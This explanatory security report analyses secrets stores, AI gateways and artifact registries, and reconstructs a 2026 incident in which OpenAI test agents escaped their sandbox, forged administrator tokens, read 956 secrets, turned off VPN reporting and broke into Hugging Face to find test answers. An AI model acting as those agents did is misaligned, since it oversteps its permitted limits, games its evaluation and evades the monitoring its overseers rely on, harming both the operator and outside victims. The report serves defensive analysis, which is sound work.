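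Many of the Vault flaws came from two parts of the program treating the same name differently. One part compared a name exactly as typed, while another ignored capitalization and extra spaces. Cyata's researchers found these mismatches by reading the source code for several weeks. The flaw that allowed the takeover had been in Vault for nine years, even though the code is open and many companies depend on it. This is evidence against assuming that experts have thoroughly checked a product because it is important.

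Cyata, which also sells security products, describes all 14 flaws as high-severity, but eight of them have scores below 7 out of 10 in its own list, and the "high" range usually begins at 7. Both makers released fixes before Cyata published the details, and CyberArk said it knew of no attacks using the Conjur flaws, according to SecurityWeek. The research therefore shows that a takeover was possible, but not that anyone lost secrets this way.

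A central store can also fail without leaking anything. If it goes down, programs that need new credentials stop working. Cyata points out that an intruder who controls the Vault server could delete the key that decrypts the stored secrets and demand a ransom from the operator. The operator needs a backup of that key where the store's administrators can't reach it.

Defenders of central stores reply that an operator can use several, each with narrow policies. How much this helps depends on what the thief needs. Suppose an operator has 1,000 secrets, and each store has an independent 1% chance per year of a complete breach. With one store, the operator loses an average of 10 secrets a year. With ten stores of 100 secrets each, the average loss is the same, but the chance of at least one breach rises from 1% to 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Splitting the store makes it much less likely that the operator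 loses every secret, but more likely that it loses some.

Splitting secrets across stores helps most when a thief needs two of them together. Suppose the operator encrypts the weight file and keeps the storage key in one store and the decryption key in another. If each store has a 1% chance of being breached in a year and the breaches are independent, the chance that both are breached that year is 0.01², or 0.01%, compared with 1% if both keys are in the same store.

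But two copies of Vault would both have had the nine-year-old flaw. If half of the 1% risk comes from flaws that the two stores share, the chance of losing both keys is about 0.5%, so the second store only halves the risk. To get most of the benefit, the operator needs stores from different makers, with different administrators, which costs more and gives the staff two products to keep up to date.

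Narrow policies limit an attacker who has stolen a program's identity, because that attacker can read only what the program may read. They don't restrict someone who controls the store itself. An AI operator can sensibly keep ordinary secrets in one main store and the few keys that give access to the weights in a separate system. A key-management service is often the better choice for those keys because it doesn't give them out.

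### AI gateways as secrets stores

Many companies use models from several providers, and some use an AI gateway, a program that forwards each request from the company's apps to the right provider. The company stores its keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and others in the gateway and gives its staff "virtual keys" that work only there.

LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, a report from the security company Sysdig, says that a single record in LiteLLM's database often holds an OpenAI key with a monthly spending limit in the tens of thousands of dollars. Such a gateway is in effect a secrets store, though a team may install it for convenience and never have it reviewed as one. One advantage it shares with a key-management service is that the apps never see the providers' keys.

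On 24 March 2026 someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site for Python packages. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the attack to the Trivy compromise. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy to check its code and automatically used the latest version. Every step of the build, including the scan, could read the environment variables that held the passwords for publishing new releases. The malicious scanner apparently took the passwords, and the attacker used them to publish directly to PyPI.

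The two versions searched each machine for environment variables, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to other computers. They sent what they found to the attacker. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), this didn't affect customers of its hosted service or users of its official container image, which uses specific versions of other packages.

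Sources disagree on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. LiteLLM also says anyone who installed the package up to 16:00 may be affected. An operator should use the longest window, since checking a few extra hours of logs takes little effort.

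One victim was Mercor, the supplier of AI training data mentioned earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported on 2 April that the company had confirmed a breach. Mercor said in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent in June to the experts who work for it, that the malware let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and that the intruder downloaded personal data. The access continued for days after PyPI had removed the packages. Either stolen credentials that still worked or malware still running on Mercor's machines would explain this.

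LiteLLM is separating tests, security scans and publishing so that a compromised scanner can't read the publishing credentials. It is also replacing its stored PyPI password with short-lived credentials, which it can get by proving to PyPI that a request comes from its own build job. This solves the first-secret problem in the same way as a cloud provider's signed statement. An attacker who controlled the publishing job could still release a malicious version, but could no longer steal a password to use later.

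Attackers can also get a gateway's keys without malware. In April 2026 LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in the code that checks virtual keys, which could let someone without an account read the gateway's database. Clark's team saw the first attempt to use it 36 hours after the warning appeared in GitHub's global database. LiteLLM had posted the warning on its own project page four days before it appeared in that database, so the flaw had been public for more than five days by the time of the attempt.

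The attacker went straight for the three tables that hold virtual keys, providers' credentials and environment settings, and ignored the tables about users and teams. Clark saw no sign that the attacker then used any stolen keys. Dholakia and Jaffer are more cautious in *Security Update*, and say the flaw's effects depend on how the customer set up the gateway and whether outsiders could reach it.

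The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including eight of the 20 PyPI releases that LiteLLM had declared clean after the March attack, and also version 1.83.0, which it had released as the safe replacement. LiteLLM's checks looked for malicious code that an attacker had added, so they could easily miss a mistake by its own programmers. LiteLLM had also said in March that, based on its investigation so far, nobody could attack the gateway without logging in, but this turned out to be wrong within a month.

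A company that runs a gateway can keep it on an internal network, where outsiders can't send it requests. The company can also give the gateway a separate key for each provider and project, so that revoking one doesn't stop everything, and set a low spending limit on each key. AI operators can help by letting customers restrict a key to certain network addresses. A thief who copied such a key from the gateway's database would have to send requests from inside the customer's network.

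## Artifact and model registries

The malicious versions of LiteLLM reached their victims through PyPI, a public artifact registry. Many operators also run a private registry for their own software, and some store their models there. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes JFrog's Artifactory as a registry that AI developers commonly use to store models, third-party packages and finished builds. An intruder with download access to such a registry may be able to copy a model, and upload access may let them change the software that serves users.

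### What a registry does

When the hypothetical operator's build system finishes a new version of the serving program, it uploads the result to the registry under a name and version number. The cluster downloads that version whenever it starts a container on a machine that doesn't have it yet.

The registry also fetches packages from outside. A large program may depend on hundreds of packages that other people wrote. When a build job needs one, the registry first checks its cache of earlier downloads. If the package isn't there, the registry downloads it from a public site such as PyPI, saves a copy and passes it on. Later jobs that need the package get the saved copy, which is faster and works even when PyPI is down.

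The registry controls access by issuing tokens. Each token has a scope, which is the list of actions it allows. A serving machine's token might allow only downloads from one repository (a section of the registry), while a build job's token also allows uploads.

Some products, including Artifactory, can store packages, container images and models in one place, but the consequences of a break-in depend on which of these the intruder reaches.

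| Registry | Contents | What read access exposes | What write access can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package registry | Code libraries | The operator's private code | Every program that later uses the library |
| Container registry | Finished programs with everything they need to run | The serving program, and any secrets that someone left in the image | The program on the serving machines |
| Model registry | Weight files and a record of each version | The model itself | The model that answers users |

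### Read access and write access

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists misconfigured access to stored files as one way to steal a model, and a compromised registry as one way to tamper with a model already in use.

Read access to a registry tends to be broad because nearly every engineer needs packages. Suppose 300 engineers at the invented operator can read everything in its registry. If a researcher uploads the weight file there for convenience, all 300 can copy it. The number of people with effective access then rises from 92 to between 300 and 392, depending on how many of the 92 are among the 300.

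A flaw in the registry can have the same effect as a careless upload. In 2022 JFrog disclosed that a user with few rights could copy any file in an Artifactory installation, because the copy function didn't check permissions properly.

Write access to a registry can undo other controls. In the earlier example, the operator cut effective access from 92 people to 52 by requiring a second person to approve every change to the serving software. This works only if nothing but reviewed code gets into production. If 15 of the 40 engineers can also upload a finished image straight to the registry, they can still act alone, and the number falls only to 67.

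Someone who can replace a model file may also be able to run commands on the machine that loads it. Many developers save models in pickle, a Python file format, and a pickle file can contain commands that run when it is loaded. Hugging Face considered banning the format from its site but chose to scan the files and label the dangerous ones, because so many developers still used it. The company recommends Safetensors, a format one of its engineers developed as a safe replacement.

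### The risks of a caching registry

Administrators often configure their machines to install packages only from the private registry. If someone replaces a package in the registry's cache, every later build that installs the package gets the replacement. The package's author is unlikely to notice, because the original on the public site hasn't changed. A cached copy can also outlast the original. PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM versions within hours, but a private registry that had saved one could have kept supplying it until an administrator deleted it.

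A caching registry also needs an internet connection, even if the machines that use it have none. Operators isolate build and test machines so that programs on them can't send data out or bring tools in. The registry is an exception to this isolation because it contacts outside servers on the machines' behalf, so it should contact only the servers its administrators have chosen. A type of flaw called server-side request forgery lets a user choose a different address. A program on an isolated machine may then be able to use the registry to reach the internet, or internal services that trust any request from the registry. In July 2026, OpenAI's models used flaws in Artifactory to get out of an isolated test environment, as the next section describes.

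An operator can avoid much of this by turning off automatic fetching for its most isolated machines. A separate computer downloads approved packages, checks them and copies them into a registry that has no internet connection. Engineers then have to wait for each new package, and the delay is easier to justify for machines that hold model weights than for everyday programming.

### The Artifactory advisories of July and August 2026

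JFrog's table of security advisories has 43 entries about Artifactory from these two months. JFrog dates 13 of them to 27 July, 25 to 12 August, four to 25 August and one to 28 August. The count below includes each entry once, under the main consequence in its title or summary.

| Class | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False administrator rights or other raised privileges | 7 | An ordinary user could obtain a signed administrator token |
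| Requests to unintended servers | 6 | A user could make the registry open an address of their choice and return the response |
| Cache substitution | 2 | Someone without an account could get untrusted package content into the cache |
| Exposed build secrets | 1 | A user who could read build records could see the environment settings of another repository |
| Other reading without permission | 11 | Someone without an account could open restricted files |
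| Other changes without permission | 8 | A user with few rights could permanently remove protected records |
| Other login and identity faults | 5 | The holder of an integration credential could impersonate other users |
| Everything else | 3 | Private encryption keys could remain in configuration files |

Many of these flaws work only under particular conditions, which JFrog mostly doesn't specify. The classes also overlap. Two of the identity faults let an attacker impersonate another user. If that user could be an administrator, those two faults would also belong in the first class, which would then have nine entries.

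Three of the seven entries in the first class involve tokens. In one, Artifactory checked that a token was genuine and came from the right issuer, but didn't check its scope. A token for a minor task could therefore give its holder much wider rights.

The table's only other Artifactory entry from the previous two years or so is from January 2026. The increase probably reflects closer searching more than worse programming, since many of the flaws also affect older versions. OpenAI researchers reported at least three of the July flaws, according to it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach*. Other companies' registries may have just as many flaws that nobody has looked for yet.

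JFrog published thirteen vulnerabilities on 27 July, but that may not be the number involved in the incident. Some reports give a lower number, including F5's *JFrog Patches Artifactory Zero-Days After OpenAI Models Escape Sandbox*, which says OpenAI's models used eight. The Dutch government's cyber security centre, NCSC-NL, attributes the incident to the July flaws as a group. it-daily reports that neither JFrog nor OpenAI had confirmed which ones the models used.

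The most serious advisory came on Friday, 28 August. In Artifactory's default configuration, an attacker with network access to the registry but no account might become an administrator. MITRE's *CVE-2026-82329* (2026), the entry in the main public list of software flaws, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. SOC Prime's *CVE-2026-82329* (2026) reports that by the following Tuesday, the security company watchTowr had seen attackers creating administrator tokens and listing users.

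Customers who ran Artifactory themselves had to install an update or apply a temporary workaround. If an operator updates its registry every 30 days, on a schedule unrelated to the advisories, the chance of an update within the four days is 4/30, or about 13%.

Attackers also used older flaws. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) notes that CISA, the US cyber security agency, added the August flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September and two more Artifactory flaws, including the scope flaw, on 11 September. JFrog had fixed the scope flaw in version 7.133.11, while several others that it announced on the same day needed version 7.133.27. The scope fix had probably been available for some time before the announcement, so customers who installed routine updates were already protected, unlike those who waited for an advisory.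 None of these notices mentions stolen models.

### Wiz's break-ins at three AI providers

In 2024, Wiz researchers reported how far they had got into the systems of three companies that run other people's models. Each time, they signed up as customers and uploaded a model or program of their own.

Wiz's *SAPwned* describes security flaws in SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models. The researchers got around a restriction on which machines their program could contact, then found an internal server that installed software on the cluster and required no login. The server held credentials with read and write access to SAP's internal container registry and Artifactory server. An attacker could have used these credentials to copy SAP's internal programs or replace them with tampered ones. The same server let the researchers become cluster administrators, which allowed them to open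 customers' private models and read the credentials for customers' accounts with other cloud providers.

SAP fixed the first problem on 16 February 2024, about three weeks after Wiz reported it. Twelve days later, Wiz reported that it had used two new flaws to bypass the fix. SAP finished the repairs on 15 May.

Wiz researchers ran their own code while Hugging Face's Spaces service was building an app for them. They found a container registry shared by many customers and could download or overwrite every image in it. Wiz recommends requiring a login even for internal registries. In a separate test, the researchers uploaded a pickle model with hidden commands and used it to get access to other customers' models. Hugging Face's scanner could mark such a file as dangerous, but the service would still run it. Hugging Face says it has resolved all the issues.

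The flaw at Replicate was in its network, not in a registry. A customer's container shared a network with a trusted Replicate program, and the traffic between that program and the company's other systems was unencrypted. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how Wiz's researchers could read and change customers' prompts and results, which they demonstrated on a request from their own second account. Replicate had known that the traffic needed encryption, but its engineers nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke (2024) explain in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* that they thought the containers' isolation gave them more time. Replicate blocked the attack on 2 February 2024 and had encrypted the traffic by 20 February.

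Whether these break-ins affected customers is harder to determine. Wiz says that no customer data was compromised at SAP or Replicate, and Replicate found no evidence that anyone else had used its flaw. But Hillai Ben-Sasson, one of the researchers, told TechTarget that across the three companies the team had "accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts", including models and data sets. The statements are compatible if "compromised" means that someone with bad intentions got the data, though that might not fully reassure customers whose private models the researchers accessed. Hugging Face had also recently started using Wiz's security products, so neither company was a neutral judge.

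### Separate registries and narrow credentials

Another server exposed the credentials for SAP's registries, so nobody had to break into the registries themselves. An operator can limit the damage from such a leak by giving serving machines tokens that only allow downloads, and only from the repositories they use. Only the build jobs need to upload. Each program should have its own credential, so that the operator can trace and revoke it separately. The operator should also revoke old upload credentials. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents used a forgotten upload credential to share information with each other.

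The operator can also keep the weights in a separate registry. In the example with 300 engineers, this brings the number with effective access back down to 92. A false administrator who took over the package registry also wouldn't control the weights. If both registries ran Artifactory, both would have had the August flaw, but an attacker had to reach a registry over the network to exploit it. A weights registry that accepts connections only from the serving machines and the build system would have been much harder to attack. The drawback is that the operator has a second server to keep up to date.

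JFrog argues that speed of repair is now the most important factor in security, and that its hosted service has the advantage because JFrog can update it for all customers at once. The company profits if customers agree, but its advisories support the point, since hosted customers had nothing to install for any of the 43 flaws. However, an operator that put its weights on the hosted service would add some of JFrog's staff to its access graph. The hosted service therefore seems better suited to ordinary packages than to weights.

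### Fixed versions and fingerprints

If a registry lets people replace files, version 4.2 of the serving program can be one file on Monday and another on Tuesday. A registry with immutable versions blocks changes to a file once it has a version number. This prevents many unnoticed substitutions, but only if the registry works properly, and an administrator may be able to turn the rule off. One of the August flaws let a user without permission to delete files modify protected package content.

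The machine that downloads a file can check the file itself using a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. With SHA-256, a common hashing method, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the cluster's settings list the hash of each approved file, the cluster can refuse any other file, even if an intruder controls the registry.

Fingerprints also protect against reused names. If a public model site lets a new user take the name of a deleted account, programs that still ask for the old account's model by name may get the new user's file. A program that checks the fingerprint can detect the substitution because the new file's fingerprint is different.

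### What a signature can and can't do

Someone has to enter the right fingerprint in the cluster's settings for every release, which takes time and can lead to mistakes. A digital signature avoids this. The build system calculates the file's fingerprint and signs it with a private key. The cluster has the matching public key, which can be used to verify signatures but not create them. Before the cluster starts a program or loads a model, it recalculates the file's fingerprint and checks the signature against it. If someone has changed the file, the fingerprint is different and the check fails.

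The cluster has to check a model's signature itself at deployment, because an attacker with administrator rights to the registry could switch off a check there. This would prevent an attacker from substituting another model for a signed one, even after using one of the seven Artifactory flaws that gave unauthorized rights. The attacker could still copy the model, since stolen weights work without a signature.

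A signature proves only that someone with access to the key signed the file. Anyone who steals the key can sign a tampered model, and the cluster will accept it. In 2023, hackers who had a Microsoft signing key used it to forge login tokens. Even if the key never leaves a key-management service, an intruder who controls the build system can have the service sign a tampered file. Requiring a second signature from a separate system, such as the one that tests new models, forces the intruder to control both systems.

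Recovering from a stolen key is also difficult. Once the operator stops trusting the key, every file signed with it fails the check, so the operator has to work out which files are genuine and sign them again with a new key. It can keep trusting files signed before the theft if it knows when the theft happened and has an independent record of when it signed each file, but Microsoft never found out when its key was stolen.

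An attacker with write access to the registry may not need the signing key. An old version of the serving program with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the attacker could offer it to the cluster as the latest release. The cluster should therefore also refuse versions older than the one it is running, unless someone approves the change.

### Alerts on large downloads

Signatures don't prevent anyone from copying a model, but a registry can record every download. If the operator's serving machines together download the 140-gigabyte model described in the section on support bundles 20 times a day, the registry normally sends out 2,800 gigabytes of weights a day. One extra copy adds 5%, which could easily pass for ordinary variation.

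An alert for each account works better. If an engineer usually downloads two gigabytes a day, a 140-gigabyte download is 70 times her normal amount. With an alert at ten gigabytes a day, a thief could still take the file in pieces, staying at the limit and finishing in 14 days. A second alert at 50 gigabytes a month would catch him on the sixth day.

Lower limits catch more thieves but cause more false alarms. Suppose the registry has 500 accounts, and ordinary work sets off the alert for one account in 1,000 on any given day. The security staff get a false alarm about every two days, which they can investigate properly. If the rate is one account in 50, they get about ten a day and may start to ignore them.

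Downloading 140 gigabytes takes 112 seconds over a connection of ten gigabits per second, so the thief will probably have finished before anyone reads the alert. But the copy may still be on a machine inside the operator's network, and the operator can disconnect that machine. Software could also pause any download over the limit until a second person approves it.

The alert has to cover every way of downloading a file, since Okta's investigators missed an intruder's downloads by checking only one.

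Even a complete record of downloads wouldn't identify everyone who can take the weights. The hypothetical operator's 25 cluster administrators could download them using the serving software's own account, for which large downloads are normal. The operator might notice such a download if no new serving machine was starting at the time. The 40 engineers who can change the serving software don't need to download the weights, because the software already has them in memory. To catch one of these engineers copying the weights, the operator has to monitor the data leaving the serving machines.

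## The July 2026 intrusions at OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published detailed accounts of the incident behind JFrog's July advisories, describing which credentials the intruders took and what those credentials gave access to. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software when AI agents running those models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the test answers. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

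The agents found new software flaws but also relied heavily on ordinary credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that once the agents could run code, they relied mainly on exposed service credentials, and that the remedies are the same as for a human intruder.

### One credential for many jobs

OpenAI's research machines ran training and test jobs in separate containers. Many of these jobs used the same credential to download packages from an internal Artifactory registry. In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it shared the credential by design. OpenAI calls it a reader credential, but in May agents had also used it to store files, without exploiting any flaw.

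On Friday 26 June, at 20:15 UTC, an agent used a flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into administrator rights. Within 22 minutes, agents had created two administrator accounts that could keep working even if somebody revoked the original token. An access graph would have shown how many jobs held the shared credential and could therefore use such a flaw once an agent had found it, though it couldn't have included the flaw itself, which was still undiscovered.

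The next day, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced the activity to a run of the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The alert may have seemed harmless because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. The agents kept their administrator rights for another eight days.

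Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the registry unavailable. Staff investigated the outage on 5 July, found changed settings and an administrator account that nobody had authorised, and realised that someone had taken over the registry. An intruder that used the registry less heavily might have stayed longer, because it was the outage that prompted the investigation.

OpenAI took the registry offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt registry online early on 6 July. New research jobs no longer received the shared credential, and OpenAI blocked the function that had produced the administrator token. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt registry. The repair had closed the route the agents had used in June, but the registry had other flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about.

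### A signing key that still worked six days later

On 13 July, at 08:46 UTC, agents ran their own code on the rebuilt registry and took the key it used to sign tokens. They used the key to forge an administrator token. Half an hour later they were using the token to list the registry's users, groups and permissions, and OpenAI didn't notice at the time.

In a separate test run on 19 July, agents based on a different research model found the stolen key material. The earlier agents had left it in a part of the registry's cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in. The new agents used it to make an administrator token, which the registry accepted. OpenAI points out that agents that could make tokens at will did not need to keep a hidden program running in the registry. Revoking a forged token would also have achieved little, because the agents could have made another until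 the key was replaced.

The earlier formula for stolen secrets gives such a key about a 93% chance of still working after six days if its owner replaces it every 90 days, and a 14% chance if the owner replaces it weekly. Weekly replacement would probably have made the key useless by 19 July, as long as the registry also stopped accepting tokens signed with the old key. But it would not have stopped the token that the agents forged on the day of the theft.

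The registry's settings also helped the agents. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026), JFrog warned in its release notes that several of the flaws could combine into a critical attack if a customer allowed anonymous access. JFrog turns anonymous access off by default and advises against it in production. OpenAI evidently allowed some, because agents could read the key material without an account. New jobs could therefore still do some things in the registry without a credential, even though OpenAI had stopped giving them a shared one.

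### The secrets store on 19 July

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, about unusual use of the registry's identities in OpenAI's cloud systems. According to OpenAI's timeline, at 14:43 agents stole build-system tokens from a machine they controlled, and used "cloud service credentials" to list and read 956 secrets in a secrets store. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the agents used the tokens to get the credentials or obtained the two separately.

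The 956 secrets included master keys for the registry and credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An intruder with a monitoring tool's credentials may be able to interfere with later alerts, though OpenAI doesn't report that the agents tried. The agents also gained administrator rights over the Kubernetes cluster and created internet-facing servers that may have exposed a limited part of the research systems.

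Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert and almost three hours after the agents read the secrets. Three minutes earlier, an agent had solved its assigned task as intended, by writing a working attack.

Limiting which secrets each identity could read would have mattered more here than shortening credential lifetimes, because the agents were still inside and could have renewed expired credentials. A registry needs only a few secrets to run, and it's hard to see why any identity the agents could reach needed to read 956. In particular, there was no obvious reason for the monitoring tool's credentials to be readable from the same place as the registry's keys.

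### OpenAI's clean-up

Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 registry repositories they had used, and shut down six groups of containers they had started. OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had taken over, then began rebuilding the whole cluster along with its database and storage. It later removed Artifactory from that research environment.

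The same day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. On 16 July, Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in by an unknown attacker. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, it confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and the companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI says that its agents' actions of 19 July did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in, which had ended six days earlier.

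OpenAI doesn't state in its report how many of the 956 secrets it has replaced. That would be useful to know, given the trouble that four missed credentials caused Cloudflare after the Okta breach.

OpenAI has also changed its procedures so that its monitoring of models' written reasoning should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff who can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes are expected to pause the activity. If those limits had applied to the alert of 19 July, the runs would have stopped by 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets.

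OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be true, but the responders in June received an alert and let the run continue, so the new rule about pausing is probably more useful than the extra alerts.

### Stored credentials at Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 working tokens belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. Early the next morning, agents extracted environment variables, including credentials, from one of the company's production workers, which are programs that process the datasets users upload. By 16:07 UTC that day, an agent had run a command on a worker, and agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

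Each credential opened something that the previous one hadn't. The table follows OpenAI's report, except for the access tool's rights, which Hugging Face described.

| Credential | Where the agents found it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 users' tokens | A public dataset | Users' accounts, with permission to upload |
| Cloud storage keys | A worker's environment variables | A storage area |
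| Worker's service account token | The worker | The secret of a tool that manages access to clusters |
| Access tool's secret | The cluster's stored secrets | Administrator rights in other clusters |
| VPN key | The cluster's stored secrets | The company's internal network |
| Code-hosting key | The cluster's stored secrets | Private code repositories |
| Signing key | Production systems | A user's private 731-megabyte file |

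OpenAI estimates that the agents needed less than 13 hours to go from running code in one worker to having administrator access across several clusters. The Kubernetes documentation warns about this kind of escalation.

The VPN (virtual private network) lets approved machines reach Hugging Face's internal systems over the internet. Tailscale (2026), which makes the VPN software, says that the agents found a key to the VPN in a stored object that held 136 keys. Hugging Face used this reusable key to add automated test machines to the network. The agents used it to add 181 machines of their own, each with the same access as a test machine.

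Hugging Face had restricted network access to its source code, so a thief with only the code-hosting key couldn't have got everything. But the cluster's stored secrets also included the VPN key, and the agents took both keys. They downloaded four private repositories and, on 13 July, changed the code in one and triggered its automated tests. Nobody merged the change into the main code, and it never reached production.

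Hugging Face reports that its detection system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, connected the evidence and flagged the intrusion. However, *Every credential was a read*, a commentary by the security company Delinea on the later technical account, notes that the system failed to escalate its finding. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, mostly over a weekend. The alerts at OpenAI on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came on weekends. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

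Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the credentials it knew about. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their tokens. Its investigators tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. They switched to an open-weight model on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. An operator that sends attack logs to an outside AI service takes the same risk as one that uploads an unredacted support bundle.

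### Where the two accounts differ

Hugging Face published its technical account of the break-in, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. It agrees with OpenAI's report on the main events but differs on how much control the agents had over Hugging Face's clusters. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* relays Hugging Face's statement that the agents held full administrator rights on two clusters within one second. OpenAI reports administrator-level access to one connected cluster, which the agents used only to take an inventory, and a highly privileged program that they started in another.

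Hugging Face's account is more self-critical than OpenAI's. In a passage that Delinea quotes, Hugging Face admits that it misconfigured the access tool and that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". The accounts may differ partly because Hugging Face describes the access the credential gave, while OpenAI describes what the agents did with it. Hugging Face's approach is safer for deciding which credentials to replace.

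The two companies' accounts of which customer data was accessed also differ slightly. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, Hugging Face says that the only customer content the agents accessed was challenge solutions in five datasets. OpenAI mentions ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models and some rows from another private dataset, but does not say whether these datasets were among the five. They may well have been, since the agents were looking for test answers.

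OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's technical account, according to Fortune (2026), so agreement between the companies is weaker evidence than it would normally be. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints the explanation that investigators recovered these from the agent's logs on an outside machine it had used. The total therefore includes only the actions they could recover. Tailscale says the agent had turned off the VPN program's reporting.

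OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, this activity seemed to go beyond what OpenAI had described. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. The researchers found no evidence that the probing led to a breach, but the published record of what the agents did is probably still incomplete.

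### What the reports establish about weights

Neither company reports that the agents copied model weights. OpenAI says that the incident happened in a research environment and didn't affect customer data or the working of its products, but that statement doesn't cover weights. OpenAI hasn't published a list of the 956 secrets, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them gave access to stored weights.

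By 23 July OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model's family. It later moved the copies it knew of to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. OpenAI may have feared that the agents had reached the old keys, but it may equally have wanted to keep staff from running a dangerous model, so these steps aren't evidence of a theft.

An agent's commands can run in one container while the model that generates them runs on separate serving machines, so control of a test machine doesn't automatically give access to the weights. The agents had gone well beyond their own containers by 19 July, but OpenAI's report doesn't describe them reaching a serving machine.

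According to Elastic Security Labs' summary of Hugging Face's account, the challenge solutions were the only customer-facing content on the site that was affected. Hugging Face also found no evidence of tampering with public models. However, the agents used the stolen signing key to forge a token that the company's internal storage service accepted. If that service also held private models, the token or another like it might have given the agents access to them.

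The agents were looking for test answers and had no apparent reason to steal weights, so the fact that they took none is weak evidence of how hard a theft would have been. A thief would also have needed to move far more data, since the 140-gigabyte model in the earlier examples is about 190 times as large as the 731-megabyte file that agents copied from Hugging Face into OpenAI's research environment on 12 July. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July. It has since added checks for unusually large transfers to its research network.

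### Which single changes would have broken the chain

The companies describe the repairs they made, but neither has tested which repair would have been enough on its own. The table is therefore an analysis based on their accounts. It considers each step separately and assumes everything else stayed the same.

| Step | Single change | What the agents could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credential becomes administrator rights, 26 June | Accept administrator requests only from administrators' own machines | Use flaws that need no administrator login |
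| Alert doesn't stop the run, 27 June | Pause a run until someone has checked every system it touched | Try again in a later run |
| Theft of the registry's signing key, 13 July | Keep the key in a service that signs but never releases it | Forge tokens while they controlled the registry |
| 956 secrets read, 19 July | Let each identity read only the secrets it needs | Read the registry's own secrets |
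| Worker leads to the clusters, 11 July | Give workers no credentials for other systems | Read the data that the workers process |
| Access tool opens other clusters, 11–12 July | Use a separate, narrow credential for each cluster | Stay in the first cluster |
| VPN key adds 181 machines, 11–13 July | Have the cloud provider confirm each machine's identity | Use machines already on the network |
| Code-hosting key opens repositories, 13 July | Limit each token to reading one repository | Copy that repository |

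The changes at OpenAI in June would have been the least certain to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI removed the shared credential and closed the flaw on 5 and 6 July, but agents reached the internet again within two days. Stopping the run on 27 June would have helped only if the investigation had gone further than the one in July. A pause would at least have given staff time to check the registry's administrator accounts, where they would have found two they hadn't created.

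Replacing the 14 exposed user tokens probably wouldn't have stopped the agents either, because they mainly needed to upload a dataset and might have done that from an account they opened themselves. Searching public datasets for exposed tokens is still worth doing to protect users, and Hugging Face could do it because it knows the format of its own tokens.

Tailscale recommended the VPN change and sells the product that would implement it, but its reasoning is sound. If the VPN had accepted only test machines that Hugging Face's cloud provider recognised, the agents would have had no key to copy to machines elsewhere. A single-use key would have been an easier improvement, because one stolen copy could have added at most one machine instead of 181.

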